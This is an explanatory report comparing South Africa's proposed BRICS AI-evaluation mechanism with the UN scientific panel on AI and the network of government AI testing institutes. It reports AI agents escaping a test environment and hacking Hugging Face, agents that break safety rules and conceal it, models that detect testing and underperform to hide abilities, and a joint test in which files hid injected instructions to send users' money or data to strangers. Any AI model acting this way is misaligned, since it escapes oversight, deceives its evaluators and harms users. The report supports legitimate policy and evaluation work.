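# South Africa's proposed BRICS mechanism for evaluating AI, compared with the UN scientific panel and the network of AI safety institutes

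## South Africa's proposal and what it left open

South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, asked the BRICS countries to create an international body for evaluating AI at their summit in New Delhi on 13 September 2026. The proposal takes up two sentences of his speech. The body does not exist, and South Africa has published no design for it. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI already does related work, assessing research on the technology. So do the AI safety or security institutes run by several governments, which test AI models and share their methods through an international network. How closely a BRICS body would resemble either depends on what South Africa meant by "evaluation".

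BRICS is named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. It has since added Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia, for a total of eleven members according to *BRICS to strengthen cooperation in ICTs* (2026), an article by the South African government's news agency, SAnews. (Saudi Arabia has never publicly confirmed that it completed its accession, and its foreign minister came to New Delhi as an invitee.) Ten more states are partner countries, a looser status: Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. The chair rotates among the members each year, and its holder hosts the leaders' summit. Brazil held it in 2025 and India in 2026. China follows in 2027 with the declared support of the other leaders, according to Zhang's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026).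 India, as chair, says the eleven members account for about 49.5% of the world's population, 40% of its economic output and 26% of its trade. The output figure evidently adjusts for local price levels, since the share is much lower at market exchange rates.

### The speech of 13 September

Ramaphosa spoke on the second day of the summit, in an open session attended by partner countries and other guests. His office published the text the same day as *Statement by His Excellency President Cyril Ramaphosa*. It has thirteen consecutive sentences on AI and also covers disaster risk, critical minerals, vaccines and payments in local currencies. Ramaphosa first said that AI could transform medicine, education, science and agriculture, and that using it well could reduce poverty and inequality. He then asked the leaders to listen to the developers of the most powerful systems, and repeated their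 warnings about advanced cyber operations, help with biological weapons, autonomous action, manipulation, mass surveillance, disruption of employment and, in the end, systems that people may find difficult to control.

He said South Africa agreed with people such as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, that AI companies should face "formal external checks, audits and government authority". He called such oversight standard practice in aviation, pharmaceuticals, nuclear power and finance, and added that technology must never move beyond "our capacity to understand it, supervise it and control it".

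South Africa therefore wants BRICS to establish "an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI". Before turning to telescopes and vaccine research, the speaker added one sentence listing four things that should support the mechanism: principles of meaningful human control, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, safeguards that grow stronger as capability increases, and investment in "sovereign AI capacity" for developing economies, meaning computing power, data, skills and models of their own.

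Ramaphosa also departed from the script to agree with a proposal by China's president, Xi Jinping, for a BRICS "AI ecosystem". Mzekandaba (2026) quotes the remark in *Ramaphosa warns against ‘reckless’ AI approach*, but it does not appear in the Presidency's text. Patel (2026) made it the headline of *Ramaphosa Backs China's Brics AI plan, warns against risks*. Ramaphosa did not say how Xi's proposal and his own fit together.

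Recent events help explain the timing. In July, as Mzekandaba recounts, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and on the weekend of the summit Amodei called for AI development to slow down. allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), a reprint from the newspaper Daily Maverick, presents Ramaphosa's speech alongside such calls from AI executives. But the published text of the speech contains no request for a slowdown. Ramaphosa asked for human governance to advance "as rapidly as artificial intelligence itself", which would mean governments catching up with developers.

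### How "mechanism" became "panel" and "oversight"

Some outlets kept the proposal's wording, as in *Ramaphosa Proposes BRICS Mechanism for Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI* (allAfrica and Whitehead, 2026). Others changed it. The summary above Mzekandaba's article states that South Africa is pushing for an "independent international panel", although the article's first sentence uses the word "mechanism". "Panel" suggests a group of experts who meet, deliberate and write, which is one of several possible designs for a mechanism.

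The word "oversight", by contrast, suggests a supervisor with powers. It appears in the headlines of SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *South Africa's president calls for independent AI oversight mechanism under BRICS* (2026), a story from the Turkish agency Anadolu. The SAnews text also softens Amodei's "government authority" to "government oversight". *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reproduces the proposal word for word, but its headline could describe almost any kind of cooperation.

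The headlines merge two things Ramaphosa said. He endorsed "oversight" of AI companies, and two sentences later he proposed a mechanism for evaluating AI.

Ramaphosa's speech describes the evaluation as independent, while Channel Africa's *SA calls for independent BRICS mechanism to evaluate AI* applies the word to the mechanism. This smaller change matters as much because an evaluation can be independent of the company whose model is being tested even if the evaluators answer to governments. An independent mechanism would also have to be free of government control, which Ramaphosa did not promise.

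Calling something a "mechanism" commits nobody to much. In the declaration they adopted at the same summit, BRICS leaders welcomed a "Global Mechanism" on the security of information technology, SAnews reports. That mechanism is a standing UN forum where states hold talks, and it has no laboratory or inspectors.

### Three things that "evaluation" can mean

In AI policy, "evaluation" covers scientific assessment, model evaluation and audit. These need different staff and different access, and they give different kinds of answer to a question such as whether a given AI model can help an attacker break into a company's computer network.

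In a scientific assessment, experts review published research and report what is known, disputed and unknown. On the network question, they would gather academic studies, developers' own test results and accounts of real attacks, and judge how reliable each is. They might conclude that models of this kind have broken into weakly defended test networks, that researchers disagree about well-defended ones, and that nobody has good data on how much the models help criminals. The experts don't have to test the model themselves, and they mainly need time and a small staff. But they depend on what others have chosen to study and publish, so their evidence may not cover a model released last week.

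Model evaluation means testing a particular model to measure what it can do and how it behaves. Here the testers build a simulated network, give the model the tools a human intruder would use, and set it a goal such as reading a protected file. They repeat the attempt many times, because a model's behaviour varies from run to run, and record how often it succeeds and where it gets stuck. This shows what the model can do alone. To find out whether it helps a person, they need a second experiment that compares volunteers who attack the network using the model with others who attack it without the model.

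How much such tests reveal depends on the tester's access to the model. Commercial models usually refuse to help with an attack. A refusal shows that the safeguard held on that occasion, but it reveals little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed it. Testers therefore ask the developer for a version with the safeguards switched off, or they work on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Even then, the result applies only to the version of the model tested, with the tools and network used in the test.

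An auditor checks a developer's practices and records against a stated standard, such as a law, an industry code or the developer's own published promise to test each new model for hacking ability before release. The auditor would ask for the test records, find out who read them and whether that person could have stopped the release, and check that the promised safeguards were running on launch day. An audit evaluates the company more than the model, so a careful company can pass with a dangerous model if the standard allows its release. Auditors also need access to the company, which only the law or the developer's consent can provide.

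South Africa's wording fits more than one of these. "Independent" and "scientific" suit a group of researchers who assess the literature, but "evaluation", as AI companies and government institutes normally use the word, means testing models. The passage on Amodei explicitly mentions audits, and "accordingly" ties the proposal to that passage. Ramaphosa also said that "AI" would be evaluated, but did not specify models or companies.

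His comparison with other industries suggests a body with more power than any of the three. An aviation authority can ground an aircraft, a medicines regulator can keep a drug off the market, a nuclear regulator can shut down a reactor, and a banking supervisor can withdraw a licence. People take their evaluations seriously because national law lets the regulators act on the results. Ramaphosa's sentence gives the mechanism no such power. Taken literally, it describes something like a second UN panel, or perhaps a testing laboratory. But the mechanism could also be the start of an inspectorate, which would fit the argument he makes in the preceding passage better.

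### What Ramaphosa did not say

Even if South Africa settled on one meaning, most of the design would still be missing. The published text leaves these questions open:

- Who would belong? "International" could mean the eleven members, the members and their partners, or any state that wished to join.
- Who would pay? Ramaphosa named no budget and no contributor. The answer depends heavily on the kind of evaluation, because testing models takes computing power and specialist staff that a review of published research does not.
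- Where would the body sit, and in what legal form? A treaty organisation, a centre in one member country, a chain of national laboratories and a working group of officials would all count as a "mechanism". The speech mentions two existing BRICS science projects, a telescope network and a vaccine centre, but Ramaphosa did not offer either as a template.
- How would it get access to models? Anthropic is an American company, and the United States is outside BRICS. That Ramaphosa and Amodei agree on the principle of external checks gives no BRICS scientist a right to test Claude.
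- When would work begin? He set no date and gave no minister or working group the task of drafting a plan.
- How would it relate to the United Nations? He did not mention the UN panel. The only reference to the UN in the whole speech concerns a resolution on the right to development.
- What would happen after a bad result? He did not say who would receive the findings, whether the public would see them, or whether any government would have to respond.

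These omissions are normal in a summit speech, where a leader has a few minutes to cover many subjects, but they mean that any description of the mechanism's membership or powers is a guess.

### The New Delhi Declaration

The leaders' joint text, the New Delhi Declaration, fills none of these gaps. They adopted it on 12 September, the day before Ramaphosa spoke, so it cannot be a reply to him. It has 140 numbered paragraphs. Zhang covers AI in one sentence, on the "immense opportunities" for growth and development. webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) covers it in much more detail.

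By that account, the leaders called for international cooperation to widen access to AI resources, promote trustworthy AI, foster AI science and innovation, and mitigate potential risks. They also asked for more energy-efficient systems. They congratulated India on its February 2026 AI Impact Summit and acknowledged China's World AI Conference in Shanghai and the high-level meeting on AI governance there. Other passages cover AI in factories, power grids, schools and health emergencies. The paragraphs on intellectual property are more pointed and address the use of protected works to train AI, fair payment for rights holders, and the misrepresentation of cultures that training data barely include.

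The closest thing to evaluation in webindia123's account comes from finance. The leaders acknowledged the efforts of a fintech working group and an information-security channel to assess the opportunities and risks of new technologies from the standpoint of emerging and developing economies. They also stressed the value of annual cyber exercises. The assessment covers only one sector and looks at new technology in general rather than AI specifically.

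Neither account mentions the UN panel or a body for evaluating AI. It is very unlikely that the leaders created such a body, because reporters looking for AI news would hardly have missed a new international one. The reporters could more easily have missed a brief mention of the UN panel in 140 paragraphs.

The leaders did commit to carrying out their 2025 statement on the global governance of AI, which held that such governance has to respect sovereignty and work within national regulatory frameworks and the UN Charter. A panel that reviews research could easily work within those terms, but a body that audits companies would need each government to give it legal authority in that country. The new declaration, published by El Ciudadano as *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), also reaffirms the "central role of the UN in the international system", which makes it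 more important to explain the lack of a link to the UN panel.

South Africa did get another idea for an expert body into the declaration. In paragraph 15 of the Chinese text, Xinhua's *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（全文）* (2026), the leaders take note of a proposal by South Africa and Brazil for an international panel on inequality. The Chinese word for "panel" is the same one used in the Chinese name of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. So South Africa was already promoting a panel on inequality when Ramaphosa asked for a "mechanism" for AI. He may have chosen the looser word to leave room for model testing or audits. It may equally be a speechwriter's habit, and the published text does not show which.

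## How the UN panel assesses research on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, a little over a year before Ramaphosa's speech. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), tasks the panel with "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The panel must produce one summary report a year and may add shorter thematic briefs. Its first publications were a preliminary report in July 2026 and a brief on an AI hacking incident that September.

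The idea for the panel came from an advisory group that UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023. Governments committed to it the following year in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation.

### How the UN chose the 40 members

The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Any qualified person could apply, and governments could nominate candidates. The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*.

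Guterres then recommended a single list of 40 names to the General Assembly, which makes the appointments. Under the resolution, he had to look for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, balance the list by region and gender, and give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. His list has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. Only China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and one member, Vukosi Marivate, is South African.

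Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep those disclosures current. The resolution does not define which interests disqualify a candidate, name anyone to check the declarations, or require a member to stand aside when the panel writes about that member's employer. This matters because some members work for AI companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names Joëlle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at Microsoft.

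### The vote on the appointments

The Assembly had adopted the founding resolution by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. Member states voted 117 to 2 in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote. The Inquirer reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

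The American representative called the panel and its companion forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The UN's summary of the debate, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, includes no explanation from Paraguay.

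Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the expert nominated by Russia. Its representative said the expert's close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Britain voted in favour, but asked the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

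The panel can't set rules or enforce standards, so it is not the regulator that the United States objected to. The vote still affects the panel's work, because the United States, which opposed it most strongly, is home to most of the companies it studies.

### How a finding gets into a report

The panel's members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel may form working groups and consult outside experts informally. For its first report, it held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online within about three months.

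UN staff help with logistics and drafting but do not control the content. Three editors from the United Nations University, for example, answer to the panel on substance and to the university only on administration. No UN office reviews or approves the findings. Governments can question the co-chairs in the General Assembly up to twice a year, but the resolution gives them no vote on the text.

The panel's 40 members apply a standard of "broad consensus" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), under which no member has to endorse every point. The *Preliminary Report* does not mark the points on which members differed, so readers cannot tell whether all 40 supported a given sentence.

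The passages on jobs show how the panel handles conflicting research. One study found that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others. Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel reported both results and took the difference as evidence that one technology can have different effects under different institutions. The two results do not establish this, because results can also differ when studies cover different workers or use different methods. Later in the report, the panel is more careful and lists the labour market among the subjects on which research does not yet support a clear conclusion.

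### The Preliminary Report of July 2026

The report came out on 1 July 2026. Its central finding is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. This leaves governments with what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma", in which they can either act now on thin evidence or wait for better evidence that may come too late.

Much of the report is about weaknesses in existing tests. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent third parties assess. Ramaphosa made nearly the same comparison in New Delhi. A model may also have memorised the answers to a public test during training, or score so close to perfect that the test can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. Some models can detect when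 they are being tested, and could deliberately do badly to hide a dangerous ability.

The panel also reports that a few countries and companies dominate AI development. In 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China held 15%. Private companies produced 91% of that year's notable models. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable systems.

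The report discusses AI's benefits at length, usually with a condition attached. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and this saved patients' sight because a care network could treat them. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved performance in mathematics practice by 48%, and a tutoring system that gave hints improved it by 127%. On a later test, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse.

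AI agents are systems that plan and act with little supervision. The panel writes that there are no scientific guarantees that these agents will follow instructions, and that cases of disobedience are accumulating.

The panel expresses uncertainty mainly in words and ranges, without the graded confidence ratings used in climate assessments. The economic growth forecasts it presents range from a productivity gain of under 1% in ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold and real wages fall sharply. It lists seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including how far AI helps non-state groups misuse biology and whether existing governance instruments work. It also warns readers when evidence is dated. For example, after citing a test in which AI agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did less well on eight-hour tasks, it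 adds that newer models will have improved on those results.

### The brief on the OpenAI incident

The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, eight days after Ramaphosa spoke. It assesses the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, Bengio lists three conditions under which people could lose control of an AI system: its goals differ from those its developers intended, it can pursue them, and nothing around it prevents that. He says all three came together in this incident, in a real system rather than a laboratory.

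The immediate lesson the panel draws is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It is more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that pursue their own aims, deliberately break safety rules and hide what they did. The brief separates what happened in July from what might happen with more capable agents. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that such systems will remain controllable.

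The panel took about two months to produce the brief, which is fast for a committee of 40, and published it unedited so that leaders would have it during the General Assembly's High-Level Week. So a body that reviews evidence can respond to a single event, provided somebody else has investigated it first.

### What the mandate leaves out

The panel does not test models. The resolution does not explicitly ban testing, but it limits the panel's assessments to existing research, which would exclude a programme of experiments. The panel also lacks the means to run one. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to find staff support "within existing resources" and encouraged donors to contribute the rest, so the panel has no dependable source of money for computing time.

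The panel also cannot demand data. The resolution does not require any company to answer the panel's questions, open its records or provide a model, and the panel has no authority to audit developers.

Military AI is also outside the panel's scope. The panel interprets this exclusion broadly, as also covering the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military domain.

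The limit on policy advice is less clear. Reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may describe a policy's effects but should not tell governments to adopt it. The Preliminary Report sometimes comes close to doing so. It states that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, calls a UN-based platform a "promising option" for talks between governments and developers, and suggests that a Global Fund on AI proposed by Guterres "may help" poorer countries. Tech Policy Press, an online publication on technology and democracy, treats the fund as the panel's own proposal and criticises it on that basis. The report's wording is weaker than a proposal, but it is still favourable to a plan by the Secretary-General, who picked the panel's members.

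### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The panel delivers its annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum the Assembly created in the same resolution. The Dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. It has no regulatory powers. Every country receives the same report at the same time, which helps governments that have no AI experts of their own.

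The first full session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the Preliminary Report appeared. More than 30 panel members planned to attend, according to the press release announcing the report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Delegates had little time to study the report, but the resolution did not require them to agree on anything. The session's formal product is a summary by its co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, which does not bind governments.

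Negotiation is left to the next round of the Dialogue. That round will take place in New York in May 2027 and draw on the panel's next annual report, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page. Its co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI. These will contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form. The current panel members serve until February 2029, so the Assembly could change the panel's mandate halfway through their terms.

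### Criticism of the panel's speed, funding and independence

The panel's 40 members, who had not worked together before, had only three months to survey the whole of AI, and the report shows signs of haste. According to the summary, automated chemistry laboratories have made materials discovery ten times faster, but the body of the report claims only that they produce ten times as much data. The summary also uses 1945 as the starting date for counting jobs that were "new" by 2018, while a later chapter uses 1940. These slips don't affect the main conclusions, but many officials will read only the summary. The panel calls the report preliminary in its title and will publish a comprehensive one in 2027, after consulting more widely with outside experts.

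The panel's funding has drawn sharper criticism. In its report, the panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, and says it could not have done its work without them. Tech Policy Press objects that the report names these donors without giving amounts, and that naming donors does not manage their influence. It also asks how the panel decides what to include when members cannot agree. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation published in the British newspaper Byline Times on 25 September, alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed, and reports that the UN has acknowledged conflicts.

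The panel points to several safeguards in its published material. Members disclose their interests and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. These safeguards are meant to stop a donor or an official from dictating a finding. They protect less against subtler influence, such as a member's reluctance to offend a funder. Publishing the donation amounts and the members' declarations would be an easy way to reassure people.

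Comparing the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) helps to assess the charge of political control. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which Tech Policy Press considers that body's worst problem of independence. They do not approve the AI panel's work this way. However, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out that all the IPCC's member states decide on its procedures in a plenary, including those on conflicts of interest. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and settled for a vague resolution. This gave the panel more freedom, but no government has committed itself to the panel's findings, and a government that dislikes them can ignore them.

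### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs an older assessment, now called the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. According to the UK government, an interim version was followed by the first full edition in January 2025, ahead of a summit in France.

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared on 3 February 2026, shortly before India's AI Impact Summit. Over 100 experts contributed, supported by an advisory panel with one representative each from 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The writers had full discretion over the content, according to the summary by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Like the UN panel's members, they review existing evidence, and they make no specific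 policy recommendations, according to the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

The two assessments overlap most on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The UN panel cites the safety report repeatedly, including on the evidence dilemma and on how companies control safety testing, so their agreement on such points should not count as independent confirmation. The UN panel also covers many subjects outside the safety report's scope, such as farming, schools, children's rights and the thousands of languages that AI serves badly.

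The safety report draws its authority from governments that attended a summit or chose to nominate an adviser, while the UN panel has a mandate from the General Assembly. Developing countries are also guaranteed a share in choosing the panel's members and leading its work. That is a considerable advantage for a government such as South Africa's, which wants a say in how the world judges AI.

### Guterres's call for a global framework

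Guterres has since asked for more than a panel. On 23 November 2026, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, he urged governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent and credible oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he said countries needed independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. He said they could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

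The next day, the UN chief told the Security Council that the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from and the Dialogue gives each of them a voice, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said governments must use both to agree on common methods for evaluating and verifying risks. He was still calling for these methods more than four months after the Geneva session.

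Guterres's proposal closely resembles Ramaphosa's. Both men want independent evaluation and openness about serious incidents, and both cite aviation, medicine and nuclear power as industries where outsiders hold companies to account. Guterres's version has a deadline and would include every UN member, but it is no more worked out than South Africa's. Its prospects are uncertain. His term is almost over, as the Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026) notes, so a successor will have to take it up. In the United States, by contrast, President Donald Trump gathered technology executives in September to sign an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

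### What the panel already gives South Africa

The UN panel already brings together scientists from many countries to review the research on AI and report without government approval, so South Africa would not need a BRICS mechanism for that purpose. South Africa has a researcher among the panel's authors and receives every report. The panel has also assessed the hacking incident that preceded Ramaphosa's speech.

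The panel does not provide South Africa with tests of particular models or the "formal external checks" on companies that Ramaphosa endorsed. In its report, the panel calls the institutions that could independently assess AI's capabilities and risks "embryonic". The most developed of them are the government institutes that test models.

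## How the network of government AI institutes tests models

The UN panel reviews tests that others have run, and government institutes run some of the most important ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, obtains new models from their developers, sometimes before release, and measures what they can do. Ten such institutes and offices belong to an international network. Each tests models under its own arrangements, and they use the network to compare methods and occasionally run joint tests.

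### The network and its change of name

Ten members launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, six months after a statement at a summit in Seoul promised cooperation on the science of AI safety. They came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. None came from a BRICS country. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members in its mission statement as "technical organisations" that would help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to minimise harm.

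The network still has the same members, but after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the UK became its coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, treated the new name as part of a trend. Earlier that year, AISI had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own name, and the US AI Safety Institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

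The UK government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It emphasises public trust, which it calls vital to AI adoption, and barely mentions harm. AISI's own work has changed less than this suggests, since it still publishes regularly on hacking, biological and chemical risks, and models that act against their users' intentions. The network as a whole has settled on the narrower aim of improving measurement, which governments can support whether they are worried about AI or want to sell it.

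That aim suits the United States, whose position has changed the most. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence", and it will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" there. NIST published this in February 2026, the same month the United States voted against the UN panel's appointments. The United States evidently prefers a small voluntary group in which its own experts help write the methods. As long as CAISI's stated purpose includes countering authoritarian influence, CAISI is unlikely to work formally with a body that includes China, Russia and Iran.

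The network has mostly produced guidance in 2026. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement and five open questions, which the members published in February. They agreed, for instance, that testers should decide what a test is for before running it, that others should be able to repeat it, and that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings. The open questions include how much testers should publish and what they should prioritise when money is short.

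In July the members met again in Seoul and completed their first best-practice guide. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the next guidance will focus particularly on AI agents.

### Testing a model, from agreement to publication

Testing an unreleased model depends on the developer's consent. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it has announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It began testing models before release in early 2024. Late that year it published the results of two such tests run jointly with its American counterpart, one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer can decide whether testers get a model, which version they get, and how long they have it.

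AISI tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. The model's cyber safeguards were off. An institute that has a model for only four days has to have its tests ready before the model arrives.

AISI built a simulated network, or cyber range, called Zero Energy to test whether a model could find its own way through a well-protected company network. The range took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. In earlier ranges AISI had planted a weak path for the model to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy, which makes a success more impressive. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every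 attempt. Because AISI had planted no path, it could not have known from those failures alone whether the model was too weak or the network had no way through.

The institutes then do trial runs. Their guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), deals mainly with simpler tests, such as sets of questions that software marks, but notes that many of the same practices apply to agents. In the trial runs, testers try different instructions and settings until the model performs as well as it can, a process known as capability elicitation. Without it, a badly worded instruction may make the model seem weaker than it is. Testers should do this tuning on separate tasks from those they report, so that it doesn't inflate the reported score. As a starting point, the guide suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20–30% unseen until the final run.

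Testers also have to choose how much computing the model may use. AISI has found that agents solve harder tasks when allowed more computing, so a low limit can make a model look safer than it is.

Scoring a range is fairly simple because the model either compromises the network or doesn't. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve runs at its median price cost roughly $2,000, so the expensive part of the test was the five months of specialist work that went into the range.

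For comparison, AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack in an earlier range, The Last Ones. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete that attack, on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) treats the new result as evidence of a rapid advance since then. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

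The test was still easier than a real attack in some ways. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A member of the public would also face the safeguards that AISI had asked to test without.

These caveats matter for the report's most consequential claim, that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. By OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is a single simulated network, so it provides little evidence about the first ability. It comes much closer to testing the second, though the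 models might have done worse with defenders present.

AISI published a summary and a technical report on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, so the public learned of the result too late for it to influence the launch. The result was still useful to organisations that have to defend themselves, and the NCSC told them to reassess their resilience.

Institutes don't publish everything. The Canadian government's institute argues in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that testers should give readers enough information to understand and trust a result. It makes an exception for details that could help an attacker, and for test questions that would lose their value if developers trained models on them.

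### The joint tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts three joint testing exercises that the network has published. The second, which the institutes reported in June 2025, tested language models in different languages. The third followed in July 2025 and tested agents. Every member except the United States took part in it.

Singapore led one half of the third exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the other, on cybersecurity. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Singapore's half in detail. The institutes put together 158 tasks, divided equally between fraud and leaks, and used them in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They gave the tasks to two models that the report does not name, a large closed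 one and a smaller open-weight one.

There were three kinds of task. In the first, the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. In the second, the request was innocent, but a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. The third kind, which the institutes used only to test for leaks, involved no attacker, but the agent could leak sensitive information by mistake. For example, it might have to post a list of messages, one of which contained a password, or send a document to a person who shared a name with someone else. The agent passed if it left out the password or asked which person the user meant. An agent failed if it refused an innocent request.

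Two other AI models marked the agents' work, and people who knew the languages then checked the marks. The institutes wanted to learn how to test agents and treated the agents' scores as secondary, so the exercise is more useful for showing what can make testers' results differ than for judging the agents.

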